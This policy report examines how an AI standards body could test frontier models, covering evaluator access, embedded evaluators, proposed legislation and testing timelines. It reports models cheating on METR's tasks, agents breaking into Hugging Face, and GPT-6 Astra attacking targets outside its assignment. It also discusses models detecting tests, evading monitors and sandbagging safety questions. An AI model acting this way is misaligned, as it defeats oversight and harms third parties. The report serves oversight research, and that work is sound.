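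The US nuclear industry is the usual example of successful self-policing. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams inspect and grade plants, and report confidentially to the companies' chief executives. A poor grade embarrasses a chief executive in front of their peers, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

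INPO has always worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses every plant and can close one. INPO had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner to change its leadership, and top executives left in early 1988. INPO understood the problem before the NRC acted, but the owner changed course only after the shutdown.

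The nuclear industry also had reasons to cooperate that AI developers mostly lack. Most electricity companies then had regional monopolies, so they could help another plant without losing customers, and an accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. A serious AI accident might also hurt every developer, but until one happens, a developer that skips a slow test can take business from the others. SAFA would therefore need more outside pressure than INPO did, but as planned it would have less.

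### The demand for government-set standards

Many critics consider government supervision insufficient because the industry would still write the first draft of the standards. On September 16, 2026, a coalition of 20 organizations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, sent the Senate's leaders a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The letter asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. It also demanded mandatory independent audits and the right of states to go beyond federal rules.

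Senator Maria Cantwell, then the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a similar plan in October. It calls for enforceable federal standards and continuous independent testing, according to Krishnan's *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI* (2026). The plan would also require developers to report incidents promptly, including loss of control over an agent and failures of critical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

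The coalition has a point about drafting. Even a supervisor that can edit a rule usually starts from the industry's draft, and it may never learn which tests the industry's experts left out. But government officials writing the standards would still need to consult those experts, since few people outside the developers have worked on frontier models. The more practical difference is that under government-set standards, developers can't avoid a rule merely by failing to propose one. Thomas's power to order a rule by a deadline would achieve nearly the same result if the supervisor used it.

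The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give the coalition part of what it wants without an SRO. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and license independent verification organizations. Developers' duties would grow with their size, measured over the previous three years.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
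| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass through a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

Each year, an auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The verifier has the harder task of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It must report at least every six months. The Under Secretary and the developer receive each report at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate the wording first, as it might under Google's plan.

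Developers would still choose and pay both kinds of assessor. The rule on pay prevents a bonus for a clean report, but an assessor could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. However, a verifier would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This threat is stronger than an ordinary licensing rule because it depends on what happens to the models. It might still come too late, since a verifier could be lenient for years before anything went wrong. Repeating a random sample of each verifier's tests would improve the chance of catching leniency earlier, and the Under Secretary could arrange this through the power to write licensing rules.

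The Act's standard is also loose. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier who expected a model to cure several diseases could accept a high chance of disaster, while another who doubted the cures would reject the same safeguards. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for assessments would need to narrow this range of judgments, or developers would seek out the most optimistic verifiers.

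Developers would not need a verifier's approval to release a model. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then issue an emergency order. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools to make developers fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation would help in some of these cases. One violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, about 7% of annual revenue for a developer just over the $5 billion line but a much smaller share for the largest companies.

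Hassabis's standards body might well fail to get a license under this system. A verifier must demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, and this body would have developers on its board and be funded by them. It could instead write test protocols for licensed verifiers to use, and the Under Secretary would decide which protocols were good enough.

### Where the legislation stands

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and it went to two House committees. OpenAI endorsed its requirement for independent audits in September. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that two days after the endorsement, Obernolte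 said he hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI package could reach the House floor in December. By mid-November, the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

The elections have changed the negotiations. The original bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on frontier developers in the areas it covers, including audits and incident reporting. Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. That would meet the coalition's third demand, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

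Other members of Congress want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed pausing advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency exists, while Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (December 4, 2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law, and lawmakers still disagreed about overriding state rules. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

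## Who designs and runs the tests, and what they are allowed to see

Even under a good statute and a watchful supervisor, a developer can influence an assessment through practical details such as which copy of the model it hands over, how much it helps the testers and who edits their report.

### One assessment from start to finish

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before its release. It described the terms of the test in enough detail to show where a developer can affect the result (METR, 2026).

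The developer first chooses what to submit. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards. If METR had received only an earlier checkpoint, it could have missed abilities that OpenAI added later. Ball notes that developers adjust their models' weights almost every week, so even a final checkpoint is soon out of date. A standards body would have to record exactly which files it tested and decide which later changes call for a new test.

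The developer also knows best how to get good work out of its model. OpenAI supplied a setup guide for Codex, its software that lets a model use tools and work through coding tasks. If assessors build a poor version of such software, they may see a model fail at tasks it can do. Developers want to bring out a model's full abilities when they are seeking a record score, but they have much less reason to help outsiders discover that it can design a pathogen. The body could require developers to share their best tools and their own scores on comparable tests. If those scores were much higher than the assessors' scores, the assessors would know they had missed something.

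METR's main test estimates the longest software task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust, but still concluded that the model was not far ahead of other leading models, partly because of benchmark scores OpenAI had provided.

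METR ran the model through an API, a connection to the developer's own computers. An assessor who works this way sends the developer every test question, which the developer could study unless it has agreed not to.

The developer's last opportunity to influence an evaluation comes at publication. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Both sides understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR says it did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The informal understanding held for a model that METR did not think especially dangerous, but after an alarming result the developer would have a much stronger reason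 to use its legal right.

### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What an assessor can find out | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary user can get the model to do | Abilities that the model's refusals hide |
| Version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | How hard the safeguards are to get past |
| Raw reasoning text | Whether the model wrote down a plan to cheat, or noticed the test | Reasoning that the model did not write down |
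| Weights | What the model can do after further training; what happens inside it as it answers | How the developer trained and used it |
| Training records and internal systems | Whether training rewarded bad behavior; whether the developer's monitors catch it | Anything the developer withheld or never recorded |

An assessor usually needs several of these. To judge the danger of a biological attack, for example, the assessor would want the version without safeguards to measure the model's knowledge, and the public version to see how easily a user could reach that knowledge.

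Hassabis wants the standards body he proposes to check that a model's reasoning text, the working it writes out before it answers, stays readable. This text is useful only if the developer has not trained the model to make it look good. A developer that penalizes a model for writing "I will hide this error" may get a model that hides the error without saying so. METR credited OpenAI with avoiding this kind of training.

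An assessor with a model's weights could run the model on its own computers, where the developer couldn't see the test questions. But the weights are also what a spy would most want to steal, and the Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. Keeping the weights on a locked machine at the developer's premises, which neither side could open alone, would reduce the risk of theft and still hide the tests from the developer.

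Testing a finished model can't reveal what happened during its development. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave well in a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. METR worries that future models may seem to misbehave less only because they have learned to evade monitors, and it thinks ordinary pre-release testing can't rule this out.

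Testers with access to internal systems have already found problems that an outside tester could hardly have found. In October 2026, an employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, reported that they had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic earlier that year, with similar results.

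But more access also gives testers more material to review. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site and had so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. A standards body with full access and too few staff would have the same difficulty.

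### Government testers

CAISI's voluntary agreements with the major developers cover pre-release testing for national-security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

The executive order of June 2, 2026 added a second voluntary route. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified benchmarks of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government early access to any model above the threshold, with protection for their trade secrets. The order states that it is not intended to create a licensing system. Because the tests are classified, developers can't train on them or easily dispute the results. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the government could widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public.

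The UK AI Security Institute, a British government unit, also depends on developers' cooperation. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed developers about outside testing, OpenAI replied that it had worked with the US and UK institutes and several private laboratories, and had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI reported the assessors' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", so readers depended on the company's judgment of what was relevant.

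In September 2026 the UK institute reported on a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an attack nobody had asked for, on simulated targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. A tester with only the public version might well have missed this, because the safeguards could have stopped the model first.

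### From approval to redaction

METR secured better terms for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text. The companies could not veto the public report, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response.

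Any company could also have left the pilot without public notice before it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could redact that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the redacted material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that its need for good relationships affected some judgments. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

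Those compromises are understandable in a pilot that any company could quit. They would be harder to justify in a standards body that companies had to join and whose main uses included comparing developers.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices and systems but stays on another organization's payroll. The two companies have carried out their pledges very differently.

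Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may publicly dispute those redactions. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

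Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic can choose its examiners and end their stay.

METR's first major report under the new terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on November 5 and covered how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the report, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations.

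Anthropic gave a plausible reason for the redactions and kept its promise not to veto the findings. But outsiders can't judge whether METR read ambiguous evidence correctly. A government supervisor could help by giving a second team the unredacted version and publishing whether that team agreed with METR.

OpenAI announced its program on November 16, with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will look for signs that models are trying to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behavior. METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and may set its own priorities within that run.

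| Assessor and host | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Its findings, with redactions in defined categories |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The material for one chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
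| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Results on released models only, after OpenAI has requested redactions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But it will also test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and it can't publish those results, even if that model turns out to be the most worrying one.

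Employees often know best what a test has missed. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), though assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on it. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

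Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but concludes that their terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. That seems right. OpenAI described its program as supporting the White House Accord, which asks only for independent assessment. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, objects that the company gives each assessor different terms. A standards body could at least set minimum terms in advance, so that assessors wouldn't have to negotiate them with the developer they were about to examine.

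### What Boeing's regulator did not learn

The FAA, Amodei's model for an AI regulator, has long relied on manufacturers' own employees to do much of the inspection of new aircraft designs. It authorizes some of Boeing's engineers to check and approve parts of a design on its behalf, while Boeing pays and manages them. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

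The 737 MAX had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed maneuvers. It later extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, but MCAS still relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS and two planes crashed, killing 346 people.

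The House Transportation Committee's 2020 investigation found that important information had never reached the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Several of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not report it. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

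Deception was another cause, besides delegation. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived an FAA group about the expansion of MCAS. The group, which decides on pilot training, dropped MCAS from its report, and airlines' manuals left it out. Boeing's pilots dealt with FAA staff directly, so taking work back from Boeing's representatives would not have exposed the deception, and the FAA also needed a right to the underlying test data.

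Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee who joins a manufacturer's certification unit and assign advisers to the unit's members. Managers may not interfere with the members' work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without the pilot. The FAA can't delegate its findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

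Google's FARO would come closest to the old Boeing arrangement, because developers would run the tests and attest to the results. But a duty to disclose would be useful under any of the designs. It could require developers to report any later change that made a model more capable, as Boeing should have done with MCAS, and any internal tests that contradicted what they had told the assessor.

Employees of AI companies who talk to assessors may need protection too. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. A statute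 could name a channel for employees to give assessors confidential information, so that they wouldn't have to guess which conversations could get them fired.

### Keeping the tests secret

A model trained on a test's questions may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Held-out tests prevent this, but Hassabis would introduce them only after a period in which developers helped write the tests. He has a good practical reason, since developers have most of the expertise. However, a developer that helped write a test knows what it covers and can train its model on similar questions without seeing the final version.

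The order also creates a problem for the move to compulsory assessment. The proof that the protocol works would have to come from the voluntary phase, when developers had helped to write the questions. When the secret tests began to determine which models could enter the market, no one would yet know whether they worked as well as the earlier ones.

The body could avoid this by writing some secret questions from the start and comparing scores. If a model got 90% on the shared questions and 70% on secret ones that experts considered equally hard, the gap would suggest that the developer had prepared its model for the shared questions. Developers could still advise on which dangers to test for, and could see questions after the body had retired them.

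A low score is a pass on a safety test, unlike on an ordinary benchmark, so a developer could train its model to fail virology questions while leaving it able to help with a real experiment. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder but not impossible. The assessor would also need to retrain a copy of the model to see whether the ability comes back, which is one of the strongest arguments for giving assessors access to the weights.

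### Tests that contain mistakes

Secrecy can also hide errors in a test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024, after professional programmers had screened every one. Developers used it for years to compare their models. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had also seen some of the problems in training.

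OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and later in the year audited that one also. These audits were useful, but OpenAI was judging tests on which it competes. A developer has more reason to look for faults in a test its model fails than in one it passes.

In June 2026, Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* with an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Specialists had written these problems with great care, so a standards body should expect mistakes in its own tests too.

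A faulty check that rejects correct answers makes a model look weaker than it is, which on a test of biological weapons knowledge would make a dangerous model look safe. The developer would have no reason to complain, and nobody else would have seen the questions. The standards body would need outside experts with permission to read the secret tests, and a budget to pay people to find errors in them. It should also recheck past results after each correction, since a model it had already cleared might no longer pass.

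### One testing body or several

A single body can hold one set of secret questions and apply the same pass mark to everyone, but it can also miss the same thing every time. The four assessors at OpenAI are studying different problems with different methods. Goodfire, for instance, analyzes a model's internal workings, while Transluce examines OpenAI's own tests. A single team would probably not have chosen all of these approaches.

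Competition among evaluators helps only if developers can't choose which results to publish. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and three evaluators each have an independent 70% chance of finding it. If the developer hires all three and may publish any one report, it will have a clean report to show about 66% of the time. If it must publish all three, the chance that every report is clean falls below 3%. Requiring every assessment to go on a public register before it begins would do a lot to prevent shopping for lenient evaluators. It would also end the silent exits that METR allowed in its pilot.

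Accreditation sets a minimum standard for evaluators. Anthropic's conditions are a reasonable start: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. But the first embedded evaluator it named was Accenture, which it pays and already runs a joint business group with, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and thinks its role looks much like contract work. An independent accreditor could apply one rule to all such cases.

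Ball favors competition among these bodies and relies on liability to discourage leniency. The government could withdraw a negligent body's license, and developers that had relied on that body could then lose their protection from lawsuits over harm done by their users, so developers would have a reason to avoid bodies known for leniency.

This safeguard is cleverer than a simple licensing rule, but it works only if developers fear lawsuits enough to value the protection and believe the government would withdraw a license. If one body had certified most of the leading developers, withdrawing its license would expose all of them to lawsuits at once, so officials might hesitate. The government could make the threat more believable by giving developers a few months to move to another body.

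A single standards body could combine some of the advantages of both systems. It could hold the secret tests, set the pass mark and run the same basic assessment on every model. It could then assign accredited evaluators to look for dangers that its own tests did not cover, as the Federation of American Scientists suggests a clearinghouse should do. Sometimes it should give two evaluators the same task without telling either about the other, because a large difference between their results would reveal a weak evaluator or a poor test.

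There are currently too few evaluators for much of a market. One evaluator, METR, is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and each company would object if its information leaked to the other. A body that assigned evaluators would have to separate the teams working at different companies and pay to train new evaluators. Otherwise, the same few people would end up checking nearly every frontier model.

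## How long it takes to gather evidence that a model is safe

Even with full access and enough evaluators, a standards body would need time to test a model, and how much would depend on what it wanted to conclude. It could most quickly show that a model has a dangerous ability, because one success proves it. If a model breaks into a properly secured test server on the first day, the tester can report the finding that day, and it would stand even if every later attempt failed.

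Showing that a model lacks an ability takes longer than showing that it has one. A model that fails to break into a computer system may be incapable of it, but the tester may also have written poor instructions, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too early. The tester has to rule out these explanations by fixing each problem and trying again. Even then, the tester can conclude only that nobody found the ability with a certain amount of effort, so finding nothing in three days of testing is weaker evidence than finding nothing in three months.

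To conclude that a model is acceptably safe, an assessor needs evidence about more than its abilities, including who will use it and for what. The assessor has to know how well the safeguards work, because a model that writes excellent attack code may be safe enough to release if its safeguards stop nearly everyone who asks for it. The assessor also has to know how the model behaves on its own, because even a model that is bad at hacking may be unsafe if it deletes a customer's files while working unsupervised. Finally, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which tests can't determine.

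A safety case combines this evidence in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, so a reviewer who disagrees can say exactly which step fails. To argue that releasing a model to the public would not noticeably raise the risk of a biological attack, for example, a developer might claim that the model gives beginners little help in a laboratory and that its safeguards block most dangerous requests. The developer would present evidence for each claim and state its assumptions, such as that the testers got the model to perform as well as it can.

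Writing the argument down also shows how long the review must last, because the review can't end before the slowest essential evidence arrives. If the claim about beginners depends on a laboratory trial, a month of excellent computer tests won't replace it.

### From one day to eight months

Running a test is often the quickest part of an evaluation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the steps in its main test of software skills. Staff connect to the model, learn how it behaves, and use a small set of practice tasks to choose the software it will work through. They then run it six times on each task in the main set. These roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but equipment breaks and some tasks need repair, so staff have to restart runs. They check the results for cheating, both by hand and with software, and several people review the suspicious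 runs. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

Evidence from trials with people takes much longer to gather. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported an eight-week laboratory trial almost six months after it ended. Studying a model's behavior can also be slow when there is a lot to read. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) about six weeks after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face ended.

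Most published dates for red-teaming, in which experts try to draw dangerous or forbidden behavior out of a model, come from developers' own documents. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects these dates up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors.

| Kind of evidence | Example | Documented time |
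|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark runs | About 1,000 runs on software tasks | About a day, if nothing breaks |
| Long agent tasks, with checking | The same tasks, from setup to reviewed result | At least one to two weeks |
| Expert red-teaming, short | CAISI on Claude Opus 4.5 | At least two to three days, within a one-week window |
| Expert red-teaming, long | Outside experts on GPT-4o | About two and a half months before launch |
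| Human trial | 153 beginners in a biology laboratory | Eight weeks; nearly eight months from start to publication |
| Tests of conduct before release | Apollo Research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Less than a week |
| Investigation of conduct after an incident | The attack on Hugging Face | Six days on site; published about six weeks after the events |

Some of these periods reflect how much time the developer allowed more than how much the work needed. CAISI had access to Claude Opus 4.5 for one week, so its few days of red-teaming don't show that a few days were enough.

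### How long testers have had

Under the European Union's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A 30-day review includes 20 to 22 weekdays, so it would just meet that figure if the developer handed over the model on the first day and there were no public holidays. Hassabis's "up to 30 days" would also allow a much shorter review.

Outside testers have usually had less than the Code recommends. The table lists periods that miclchen found for models released in 2025 and 2026.

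| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute; Apollo Research | Less than a week each |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
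| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute; CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The list leaves out tests whose length nobody published, so it may not represent the whole industry. But OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its longest continuous period of outside access before a release was more than two weeks and no more than three, which supports the upper end of the list. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

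*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that testers with one to three weeks can use existing benchmarks and basic prompting, which often reveal only the obvious problems. Testers usually can't design a new test, build special software for the model, or repeat a test that went wrong in that time. A short review may therefore find a dangerous ability, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the model has none.

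Apollo Research ran into this limit with Claude Opus 4.6. It received one version of the model on January 24, 2026 and another two days later. Apollo expected that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Giving no assessment was more useful than a reassuring report based on the wrong experiments, but Anthropic still released the model on schedule, on February 5.

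### A biology trial with 153 beginners

Hong's team tested whether AI models help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Models score well on written biology tests, but a person who gets a good answer from a model may still contaminate the cells. The team recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

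The trial ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory, a list of goals and no instruction except safety training. They had to work out which materials to request from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. In the main sequence of tasks, they had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

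Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but chance could plausibly explain that difference. The researchers later pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

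The trial was too small because the work proved harder than almost anyone expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A new trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would need at least 250 people in each group. More laboratory space would let them all work at the same time, but the trial would still take at least as long as the cells need to grow.

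The available models also changed during the trial. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, too late to make much use of either. By the time the paper came out on February 18, 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

The trial is still the best public evidence on its question. Models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A body that relied on cheaper, written biology tests would have missed both findings and probably overestimated the danger from the models of mid-2025. It would have no comparable trial to check whether written tests also overestimate the danger from the models of late 2026.

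### Tasks too long to measure

METR's main test estimates a task length, which METR calls the model's "time horizon". METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, but only to 31. With so few long tasks, a handful of results can change the estimate a lot.

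GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating left METR with two very different estimates of the model's time horizon. When METR discarded the runs in which the model cheated, it had no data for several of the long tasks. The estimate became 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). Another month of testing on the same tasks would not have helped much, because METR needed longer tasks that were harder to cheat on.

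Such tasks take a long time to make. METR usually pays skilled people to attempt each one to measure how long it takes a human, and each attempt at a 40-hour task takes a working week. METR could hire several people at once, but the work would have to be finished before the model arrived for a 30-day review.

Some tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. He would have to buy information about the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would lose much of its value as a secret test once the software's maker found and fixed it.

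Mistakes can also surface after publication. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical error that had affected its published time horizons.

### Six weeks to understand one week

The investigators of the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face concentrated on July 7 to 13, 2026. They first visited OpenAI on July 29, planning to stay two days, and began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The last visit ended on August 16, and the report appeared on August 26.

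The extra visits improved the findings. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the agents' messages, was a stage in a project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to an agent that had been organizing much of the others' work. One of the AI agents they used for the analysis had also missed a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time.

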